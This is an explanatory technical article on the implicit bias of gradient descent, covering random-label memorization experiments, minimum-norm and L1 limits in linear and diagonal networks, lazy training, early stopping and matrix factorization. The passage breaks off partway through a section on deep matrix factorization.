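# Implicit regularization and simplicity biases of gradient-based training

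## The question: which of many perfect fits does training choose?

Implicit regularization, also called implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the same data equally well, even though the training objective doesn't favour them. Most work on it concerns neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units and controlled by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A modern network usually has far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights reproduce every training example but can give different outputs on other inputs. Training still tends to find settings that do well on new inputs. One common explanation is a simplicity bias, a preference for functions that are simple by some measure. Researchers have debated since the mid-2010s which measure that is and what causes the preference.

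### Loss, descent and perfect fits

Training begins with a set of examples, each an input paired with the output it should produce. The training loss, written $L(\theta)$, measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, on average over the examples, when its weights are $\theta$. A usual choice is the mean squared difference, which is zero only when every output is exactly right. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, weight by weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

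$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate, and the starting weights $\theta_0$ are usually random. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. In the short survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) works mainly with gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights follow a smooth curve, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Gradient flow is often easier to analyse, and many theorems hold only for it.

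A network is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data. *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent* (Min, MacDonald and Vidal, 2024) uses the cruder but more common test of having many more parameters than training examples. An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights, or the function it computes, that fits every training example exactly. Under the squared loss, all interpolating solutions have zero loss and zero gradient, so gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches, and the loss gives no reason to favour one over another.

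Engineers can use explicit regularization to make training prefer some fits over others. Weight decay, for instance, amounts to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training favors smaller weights among equally good fits. Any preference that remains without a penalty in the loss is implicit. For regression problems, Vardi's ideal description of this preference is a function $R(\theta)$ such that gradient flow, when it reaches zero loss, ends at the zero-loss weights that minimize $R$.

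### Four labelled rows, sixteen rules

A toy case shows why there has to be some preference. Suppose the inputs are three-bit strings and only four of the eight possible strings have labels.

| Input | Label in the training data | Rule A: copy the first bit | Rule B: 1 if the number of ones is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | none | 0 | 1 |
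| 010 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | none | 1 | 0 |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree on every other string. Fourteen other rules fit equally well, because each of the four unlabelled strings can take either value. Whichever rule is true, a learner that picked one of the sixteen at random would get half of the unlabelled strings right on average. To do better, it needs an inductive bias, which is anything apart from the data that makes a learner extend the examples one way rather than another. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, distinguish two kinds of inductive bias. A restriction excludes some functions beforehand. For example, if a learner can only copy or flip a single bit, Rule A is the only one of the sixteen it can choose. A preference leaves all sixteen rules available and ranks them.

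Whether Rule A is simpler than Rule B depends on how the data are recorded. Rule A is simpler in the original notation because it looks at fewer bits. But suppose we replace the first bit with one that is 1 when the original string has an odd number of ones. Rule B now copies the first bit, and Rule A has to count ones across all three. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, against much of the literature, that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that ties it to good performance on new data. The classical theorems of learning theory concern the simplicity of the whole class of functions a learner can return, not of a single function. So a claim of simplicity bias has little content without a measure of simplicity, and someone still has to show that the measure suits the problem.

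### Two experiments

In the classical theory, the capacity of a class of functions is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. When capacity is small relative to the number of training examples, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights. One would therefore expect that as a network grows, test error, the error on examples held out of training, falls while the network is too small for the task and rises once it is large enough to memorize the training examples.

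Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, tested whether test error rises as a network gets larger. They trained networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The data were 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 40,000 small photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10, all shrunk to 100 pixels. They ran SGD to convergence with no explicit regularization and varied only the number of hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units (about 3,500 weights) were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the images, which happens on MNIST at about 455 units.

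To test whether larger networks did better only because they could better express the true pattern, the three researchers built data whose pattern a small network could express in full. They trained a network with 4 hidden units on MNIST (16 on CIFAR-10), changed every label to agree with its outputs, and then trained networks of many sizes on 2,000 of the relabelled images. Test error still kept falling as the networks grew past the size needed for zero training error. When they randomized five per cent of the labels, they saw no significant overfitting. Explicit weight decay helped slightly but did not change the trend. They also replaced SGD with batch conjugate gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, and the results hardly changed, so the randomness of SGD was probably not the cause.

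Their explanation was that the optimization steers towards a solution of low complexity, "perhaps norm", where a norm measures the size of a vector or matrix. They added that for large networks the vast majority of perfect fits would overfit horribly. They did not measure this, and it has become one of the most contested claims in the field.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, asked whether such networks are unable to memorize. They trained several standard networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then again after replacing each label with a randomly drawn class, so that the labels had no relation to the images. They kept the step sizes and other settings the same. The accuracies below come from runs without weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

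| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

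Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly but performed at chance on new images. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a fraction of the labels, the networks still reached zero training error at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task.

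A theorem in the same paper helps explain the result. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can produce any desired outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. The construction uses $d$ weights to project all the inputs onto one line, in a direction that keeps them distinct. It then places the threshold of one hidden unit just below each projected point. Only the first unit is active at the lowest point, so its output weight can be set to give the right answer there. Two units are active at the next point, and the second output weight corrects the remaining error. Repeating this step up the line fits all $n$ points, using $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights. For CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues prepared it, the total is roughly 102,000 weights, and their small Inception had sixteen times as many.

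These results rule out the explanation that training can reach only a simple class of functions. No simple function matches random labels, so training error on them would have been high, and it was not. Explicit regularization helps, but it is not a full explanation either. On ImageNet with the true labels, switching off every regularizer lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. That leaves a preference among functions that depends on the data. The same network and training procedure find a function that generalizes when the labels have a pattern and memorize the labels when they have none. The classical theorems still hold, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, because they give conditions that guarantee good performance but do not rule it out when those conditions fail.

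In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they named double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises as the model approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data, then falls again beyond that size. Vardi reports the common belief that implicit bias causes the second fall, because a larger model can fit the data perfectly in more ways, which gives the bias better fits to favour.

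### The search since 2014

From 2014 to 2018, researchers proposed that training chooses the fit that minimizes some norm. Neyshabur and colleagues suggested the idea, a 2017 conjecture proposed the nuclear norm for matrix problems, and in 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on linearly separable data converges toward the widest-margin classifier, which is equivalent to a minimum-norm solution. Zhang and colleagues had already found a reason for doubt. On MNIST, preprocessing the images halved the test error of a minimum-norm fit while its norm rose from about 220 to 390, though the comparison is loose because the two norms belong to different representations of the images. Doubts grew between 2019 and 2021, beginning with an argument by Arora and colleagues that standard penalties cannot express what gradient-based training does. Also in 2019, Pérez and colleagues observed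 that networks favor simple functions whatever the optimizer. This rival idea led in 2022 to the volume hypothesis of Chiang and colleagues, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the space. If so, good generalization comes from the architecture, and gradient descent is incidental. Since 2024 the emphasis has been on measurement. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared trained networks with randomly drawn ones that fit the same data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) extended the question of random drawing to a small language model, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved that in matrix factorization the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth. Pakman, Kreimer and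 Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the advantage of gradient training over random drawing generally shrinks as the training set grows, at least up to 600 images. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to estimate the hidden penalty from the weight updates, and observe that rigorous analysis is still mostly confined to simple settings.

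### Architecture, starting weights, optimizer

Much of the disagreement in this history is about where the preference comes from, and there are three places to look.

One is the architecture, together with the parametrization, meaning the way the weights combine to give the function. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the fully connected network with three hidden layers and the small Inception both fit the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracies are 52% and 86%, even though the fully connected network has more weights. Architecture can also matter when the set of available functions stays the same. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) compares fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks that have no nonlinear units, so each computes only a weighted sum of its inputs. When the three start from identical coefficients on the same regression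 problem, they take different paths, because a small step in the weights changes the coefficients differently in each design.

The starting weights can also affect which perfect fit training reaches. Vardi explains that gradient flow on a linear regression problem ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, so a different start can lead to a different fit. In some networks, the scale of the starting weights also changes which norm training keeps small.

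The choice may also depend on the optimizer, including its rule for updating the weights, its step size, and the noise from small batches. The evidence on noise is mixed. Neyshabur and colleagues got nearly the same results without it. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) starts from the opposite observation, that full-batch gradient descent generalizes poorly on practical networks, and proves that the noise helps in a simplified network.

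Peleg and Hein varied all three sources on one small problem. They took 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, all of which labelled every image correctly. Networks with randomly drawn weights, kept only if they happened to fit, averaged 82.8% on test images, which reflects the architecture without an optimizer. SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, averaged 83.6%, only 0.8 points higher. From a standard starting scale, the same SGD averaged 96.3%. Peleg and Hein trace the gap between the two SGD results to the size of the outputs. Large starting weights give large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the labels are right. The gradients then vanish, and training effectively halts with the decision boundary still close to the examples. The test was very small, and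 the gap may not carry over to larger problems, but it shows that any estimate of what gradient descent contributes should specify the starting weights.

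## Linear regression: how the start, the parametrization and the stopping time set the answer

Linear regression predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs, and its choice among perfect fits is simple enough to work out by hand. Take two weights and one training example, with input $(1, 2)$ and output 5. A perfect fit has to satisfy

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5.$$

The solutions form a line through $(5, 0)$, $(1, 2)$, $(0, 2.5)$ and $(-3, 4)$. On the new input $(1, 0)$, these four solutions predict 5, 1, 0 and −3.

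### Plain weights: the nearest fit

Let $r = w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$ be the error and $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$ the loss. The gradient is $r \cdot (1, 2)$, so it is always a multiple of the data vector $(1, 2)$. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form $(c, 2c)$, and the only perfect fit of that form is $(1, 2)$, because $c + 4c = 5$ gives $c = 1$. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the error, and the weights go from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, then $(0.75, 1.5)$, and so on towards $(1, 2)$.

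This path meets the line of solutions at a right angle, so $(1, 2)$ is the solution closest to the origin. Its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) is about 2.24, the smallest of any solution, compared with 2.5 for $(0, 2.5)$ and 5 for $(5, 0)$. From a start at $(3, 0)$, the weights again move parallel to $(1, 2)$ and end at $(3.4, 0.8)$, the solution closest to $(3, 0)$.

The same argument works for any number of examples. Each gradient is a combination of the input vectors, so the total movement from the start is also a combination of them. Two perfect fits give the same output on every training input, so the difference between them is perpendicular to all of those inputs and hence to the movement. By Pythagoras, any other perfect fit is further from the start than the one training reaches. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*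 (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) gives a short proof that covers changing step sizes, as long as training reaches zero loss. Small random batches make no difference, because the gradient of a batch is also a combination of input vectors.

The result is exact only for linear models. It can fail for a single ReLU unit, because an example on which the unit outputs zero contributes nothing to the gradient. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models with one or two such units on random inputs of very high dimension, where the input vectors are nearly perpendicular. Gradient descent ended close to the minimum-L2 fit, with a gap of order $\sqrt{n/\|\lambda\|_1}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the total variance of the inputs, which equals the dimension when every input coordinate has variance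 1. This approximation can fail for badly arranged data.

### Squared weights: the same equation, another answer

We now write each weight as a difference of squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and train $u$ and $v$ instead of $w$. This model is a diagonal linear network, in which each input passes through its own hidden units and the inputs combine only in the final sum. It can represent the same linear functions as before. We start every $u_i$ and $v_i$ at $\alpha$, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ again start at zero.

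Write $x_i$ for the inputs, so $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. Under gradient flow the equations are

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -2 r x_i u_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = 2 r x_i v_i.$$

Each $u_i$ changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows exponentially while the error $r$ is negative, and $v_i$ shrinks in the same way. Let $\nu$ stand for $-4$ times the integral of $r$ over the whole of training. The solution is $u_i^2 = \alpha^2 e^{\nu x_i}$ and $v_i^2 = \alpha^2 e^{-\nu x_i}$, which gives

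$$w_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(\nu x_i).$$

Only $\nu$ is unknown, and the training example determines it through $2\alpha^2(\sinh \nu + 2\sinh 2\nu) = 5$. Solving this equation for several starting sizes gives the following results.

| Starting size $\alpha$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | L1 norm | L2 norm | Growth of $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.499 | 2.501 | 2.499 | 1,581-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 | 2.508 | 2.492 | 158-fold |
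| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 | 2.578 | 2.427 | 15.6-fold |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 | 2.962 | 2.238 | 1.56-fold |
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 2.236 | 1.005-fold |

A large start gives the old answer, $(1, 2)$. A small one gives almost exactly $(0, 2.5)$, which has the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of any solution and puts all the weight on one input. Exponential growth explains the difference. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the weights have to grow a great deal before they fit the data. While $u_1^2$ grows 158-fold, $u_2^2$ grows by the square of that factor, about 24,900-fold, because its input is twice as large. The second weight therefore fits the data while the first is still close to zero. At $\alpha = 10$ the fit needs a change of only half a per cent in $u_2$, and exponential growth is nearly linear over so small a change.

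Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the exact quantity that this training minimizes. In the one-equation case it follows from rearranging the solution as $\operatorname{arcsinh}(w_i / 2\alpha^2) = \nu x_i$. With plain weights, the final $w$ was itself proportional to $(1, 2)$, which is the condition for minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum w_i^2$ along the line of solutions, since the derivative of that sum with respect to $w_i$ is $w_i$. Now $\operatorname{arcsinh}(w_i/2\alpha^2)$ is proportional to $(1, 2)$ instead, so the final weights minimize the function that has this derivative. Integrating gives

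$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z \operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

Woodworth and colleagues proved, for any number of weights and examples, that whenever gradient flow on this model reaches zero loss, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest $Q_\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, $z$ is small and $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so $Q_\alpha$ behaves like the squared L2 norm. When $\alpha$ is small, $q(z)$ grows like $|z| \log |z|$, and since the logarithm varies slowly, $Q_\alpha$ is close to a multiple of the L1 norm.

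Training plain weights ends at the perfect fit closest to the start. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the same rule, with distance measured in $u$ and $v$, gives the right answer at both extremes of $\alpha$ but is wrong for intermediate $\alpha$. They also showed that the penalty this rule implies approaches the L1 norm much faster than $Q_\alpha$ does as $\alpha$ shrinks.

The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when the start is large. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ start at $2\alpha$ while $u_2$ and $v_2$ start at $\alpha$, then for large $\alpha$ the answer moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(2.5, 1.25)$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the answer still approaches $(0, 2.5)$.

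### How small the start must be

Woodworth and colleagues proved bounds on how large or small $\alpha$ has to be. The squared L2 norm is within a factor $1 + \epsilon$ of the minimum if $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold that grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$. For the L1 norm, their sufficient condition is that $\alpha$ is below an exponentially small threshold, with a term of the form $\exp(-d/(\epsilon \|w^*\|_1))$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $w^*$ is the minimum-L1 fit.

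This guarantee is very loose for the equation above. It requires an $\alpha$ near $10^{-71}$ to be within 1% of the minimum L1 norm, when about 0.03 is enough. But a very small $\alpha$ does become necessary when the two inputs are nearly equal, as in $w_1 + 1.1\,w_2 = 5$. The minimum-L1 solution is then $(0, 4.55)$, yet a start of $\alpha = 0.01$ leads to $(1.30, 3.36)$. The second weight still grows faster, but by so little that the first keeps up for most of training. Bringing the first weight down to 0.016, as in the original problem, would take an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-13}$. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this slow approach to the small-start limit may explain why researchers had found the limit hard to demonstrate in experiments on matrix problems.

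Greater depth makes the L1 limit easier to reach. For $w_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$, a diagonal network of depth $D$, they proved that the limits are again the L1 norm for small starts and the L2 norm for large ones, but from $D = 3$ on, a polynomially small $\alpha$ is enough for the L1 limit. In the harder equation, with $\alpha^D = 10^{-4}$ at both depths, the first weight ends at 1.30 with depth 2 and at 0.06 with depth 3.

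This bias also differs from that of weight decay. In a depth-$D$ network of this kind, penalizing the squared weights is equivalent to penalizing $\sum_i |w_i|^{2/D}$, which favours sparse solutions more strongly as depth grows. Gradient flow on the squared loss from a small start instead has the same L1 limit at every depth.

The choice between the limits can decide whether the model generalizes. Woodworth and colleagues considered a problem with $d$ inputs of which only $k$ matter, with random Gaussian inputs and a little noise in the outputs. The minimum-L1 fit generalizes well from on the order of $k \log d$ examples. The minimum-L2 fit also matches the training data perfectly but needs on the order of $d$ examples to generalize. In their simulations, the largest start that still led to good generalization was tiny when there were barely enough examples and much larger when there were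 slightly more. Very small starts slow training, because the gradient is zero when every $u_i$ and $v_i$ is zero, and training that begins near that point takes longer to leave it. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend the largest start that still gives good generalization.

All of this assumes infinitely small steps. With real steps of size $\eta$, one update multiplies $u_i$ by $1 - 2\eta r x_i$ and $v_i$ by $1 + 2\eta r x_i$, so it multiplies their product by $1 - 4\eta^2 r^2 x_i^2$. Gradient flow keeps this product at $\alpha^2$, but finite steps shrink it. In the original equation, the first step at $\eta = 0.01$ multiplies it by 0.99 for the first weight and by 0.96 for the second. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved the general version for diagonal networks of any depth. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent converges to the point gradient flow would reach from a slightly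 different start, and the shift in the start is at most proportional to the largest step size. An earlier discrete-step result for deep diagonal networks required exponentially small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut also extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent and relate the limit to a weighted L1 norm, in which the shifted start sets how much each weight counts. The example shows how this unequal weighting arises, since the effective start shrinks more for the weight with the larger input.

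### Lazy and rich training

The two ends of the table illustrate two regimes that also occur in nonlinear networks. In the lazy regime the weights barely move, so the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Training then has the same bias as plain linear regression, toward the smallest L2 change in the weights. The neural tangent kernel, a similarity function between inputs, governs what the network learns. In the rich regime the weights move far enough for the linear approximation to fail, and the network can learn new features.

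Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a test for the lazy regime. Let $h$ be the function from weights to outputs, $Dh$ its first derivative and $D^2h$ its second. For the squared loss with targets $y^*$ and starting weights $w_0$, training is lazy when

$$\kappa = \|h(w_0) - y^*\| \, \frac{\|D^2 h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1.$$

The quantity $\kappa$ measures how fast the model's slope changes relative to how fast the loss falls. If $\kappa$ is tiny, the loss reaches zero before the slope has changed much. It equals $1/(2\alpha^2)$ for the squared-weight model on $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, which is 0.005 at $\alpha = 10$ and 5,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

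The test does not involve the number of weights, though earlier work had tied lazy training to very wide networks. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor. Width matters through the same kind of scaling. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a factor $a(m)$ in front of their sum becomes lazy as it widens if $m \cdot a(m)$ grows without limit. The common choice $a(m) = 1/\sqrt{m}$ therefore leads to lazy training, while $1/m$ does not.

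Experiments by Chizat and colleagues suggest that successful networks are not lazy. They trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, from starting weights of various sizes, on labels generated by a network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. Error on new inputs rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. Deep convolutional networks for image recognition also got worse in the lazy regime, where they did no better than some classical linear methods. Theorems about lazy training are therefore limited as explanations of practice, since they may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

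In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments on deep nonlinear networks, standard starting scales fell right at the edge of the lazy regime. They take this as support for their view that models do best at an intermediate scale, small enough for them to generalize and large enough for them to train easily. This remains a conjecture, because the exact formula for $Q_\alpha$ holds only for the diagonal model. The gap that Peleg and Hein found between two starting scales is also consistent with this view, although they attribute it to vanishing gradients.

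### Stopping early

So far training has run until the fit was perfect. When the outputs contain noise, a perfect fit also reproduces the noise, and practitioners often stop sooner. With plain weights, we can describe exactly what stopping at time $t$ does.

Collect the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and take half the mean squared error as the loss. The matrix $X^TX/n$ has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and for each one an eigenvalue $s$ that measures how strongly the inputs vary along it. Under gradient flow the directions do not interact. If $p^*$ is the value that a full fit would give the weights along one direction, then the current value $p$ obeys $dp/dt = s(p^* - p)$. Starting from zero, the solution is

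$$p(t) = p^*\left(1 - e^{-ts}\right).$$

Training therefore fits directions with large eigenvalues first and never changes the weights along a direction with eigenvalue zero. In the example with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, the eigenvalue along $(1, 2)$ is 5, so training stopped at $t = 0.1$ gives 39% of the final answer, about $(0.39, 0.79)$. Along the perpendicular direction $(2, -1)$ the eigenvalue is zero, so training from zero adds nothing in that direction and ends at the minimum-L2 fit.

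Ridge regression, the standard explicit remedy for noise, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error. It fits a fraction $s/(s + \lambda)$ of each direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared ridge regression with early stopping by setting $\lambda = 1/t$. The results for a strong and a weak direction at $t = 10$ ($\lambda = 0.1$) are as follows.

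| Eigenvalue $s$ | Fraction fitted, stopping at $t = 10$ | Fraction fitted, ridge with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Penalty equivalent to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Both methods fit most of the strong direction and less than a tenth of the weak one. The last column uses an exact result from the same paper, that stopping at time $t$ gives the same weights as a regression with penalty $s/(e^{ts} - 1)$ in each direction, where $s$ is that direction's eigenvalue. This penalty is close to ridge's $1/t$ in weak directions and almost vanishes in strong ones. Computing it requires the eigenvalues of the data, and a later section covers attempts to estimate such a penalty from gradients alone.

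Ali and colleagues proved that with $\lambda = 1/t$, the risk of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, where risk is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights. The bound holds for any stopping time, inputs and true weights. The proof splits the risk in each direction into two parts. The first comes from the share of the true signal left unfitted, which is $e^{-ts}$ for early stopping and never larger than ridge's $1/(1 + ts)$. The second comes from the noise that the method fits. Early stopping fits at most 1.2985 times as much of a direction as ridge does, and this part of the risk grows with the square of that amount, which gives the factor of 1.69.

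Averaged over true weights with no preferred direction, the risk of early stopping at its best time is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge at its best $\lambda$. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.0036. The bound of 1.69 also holds for errors in predicting new outputs when they are averaged in the same way, but Ali and colleagues did not know whether it holds for those errors with every set of true weights.

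The usual way to decide when to stop training is to hold back some of the data and watch the error on it. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, derived a stopping time for gradient descent on regression problems with a fixed kernel, using only the training data. They proved that it achieves the best possible rate of error for several classes of smooth functions, and in their simulations it compared favourably with a rule based on held-out data.

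### Which preference is best

An L1 bias helps when few inputs matter, and an L2 bias helps in other problems. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) asked which bias gives the lowest error on new data. For each convex penalty that is a sum of one term per weight, they considered the perfect fit with the smallest penalty. Mirror descent can reach each such fit without adding the penalty to the loss. It applies gradient steps to a transformed copy of the weights, and the transformation determines the penalty. In the limit of small steps, training $u$ and $v$ in the squared-weight model amounts to mirror descent on $w$ with $Q_\alpha$ as the penalty.

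For Gaussian inputs, with the numbers of weights and examples growing in proportion, they derived a lower bound on the error of any such fit. The bound depends on the ratio of weights to examples, the noise, the eigenvalues of the input covariance and the distribution of the true weights. Under some further conditions, they constructed the penalty that attains the bound, and they found a special case where the minimum-L2 fit, the one that plain gradient descent finds, is optimal. The best bias therefore depends on facts about the true weights that the learner usually doesn't know.

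Sparse solutions are not always better in practice either. Varma and Hassibi cite a 2019 experiment by Azizan and Hassibi that trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 using several versions of mirror descent. The version with an L1 penalty produced sparse weights and did worse than ordinary SGD. The best test accuracy came from an L10 penalty, which mainly penalizes the largest weights and so makes the network rely on many weights.

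## Completing a matrix: low rank, and the limits of norms

In the squared-weight model, each weight was built from products of trained numbers, and starting training from small values led to the fit with the smallest L1 norm. Matrix factorization similarly builds a whole matrix as a product of trained matrices. The usual test problem is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. A common example is a table of film ratings with one row per viewer and one column per film, where most viewers have rated only a few films.

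Any value in a missing entry fits the known ones equally well, so the task is hopeless unless the matrix has some structure. The structure that researchers usually assume is low rank. Any matrix $W$ is a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top,$$

where each piece is a column $u_r$ times a row $v_r^\top$. The columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the rows. The numbers $\sigma_r \ge 0$ are the singular values, which give the size of each piece, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. In a rank-1 table of ratings, every row is a multiple of the same row, as if all viewers had the same taste and differed only in how generously they scored.

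The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. It relates to rank as the L1 norm relates to the number of nonzero weights. If the true matrix has low rank and the learner knows enough randomly chosen entries, then under some technical conditions the true matrix is the one with the smallest nuclear norm among all matrices that match those entries.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

If a learner has one weight per matrix entry and starts them all at zero, the weights for the missing entries stay at zero because the loss does not depend on them. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) wrote the matrix as $X = UU^\top$ and trained $U$. They made $U$ as large as $X$, so the factorization put no limit on the rank. In one experiment they took a 50×50 matrix of rank 2 and gave the learner 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of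 the entries. That is far too few to determine the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix of this size, yet gradient descent from small initial values recovered the matrix well.

They also tried a set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 viewers.

| Method | Test error | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the smallest nuclear norm | 0.288 | 8,391 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 0.263 | 8,876 |
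| Gradient descent on the entries | 1.000 | 20,912 |

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that as the step size and the starting weights shrink to zero, training a full-size factorization leads to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. To look for exceptions, they went through 150,000 completion problems on 3×3 symmetric matrices, discarding those with no valid solution. When the starting weights were small, most runs ended close to the minimum nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for the largest deviations.

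Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Training from a multiple of the identity matrix then never changes the eigenvectors of $X$. Only the eigenvalues change, and they behave like the weights in the squared-weight model, so starting from small values minimizes their L1 norm, which is the nuclear norm of $X$. But two known entries in the same row are enough to stop the measurement matrices from commuting. The result then depends on the order of the updates, and a contrived sequence of errors could lead training to almost any matrix. The researchers expected the errors in real training to change too smoothly for this to happen.

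The optimizer also matters more here than in linear regression, where momentum (reusing earlier gradients in each step) still leads to the minimum-L2 fit. Gunasekar and colleagues pointed out that in the factored problem, the set of matrices that gradient flow can reach is curved, so training with momentum or large steps can leave that set.

In some of their experiments, training ended at a solution whose nuclear norm was visibly above the minimum. They attributed this to an initialization that was not small enough or to numerical error, but acknowledged that the conjecture might need weakening.

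### Why large singular values grow first

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, took the gap more seriously. They studied products of $N$ matrices, $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, which are the same as linear networks with $N$ layers. For gradient flow, they proved that each singular value of the product changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = N \, \sigma_r^{\,2 - 2/N} \, g_r, \qquad g_r = -\langle \nabla \ell(W), u_r v_r^\top \rangle.$$

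Here $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the product, and $g_r$ is the rate at which the loss falls as component $r$ grows. The theorem assumes a balanced start, meaning that neighbouring factors have matching sizes. This is approximately true when all the weights start near zero.

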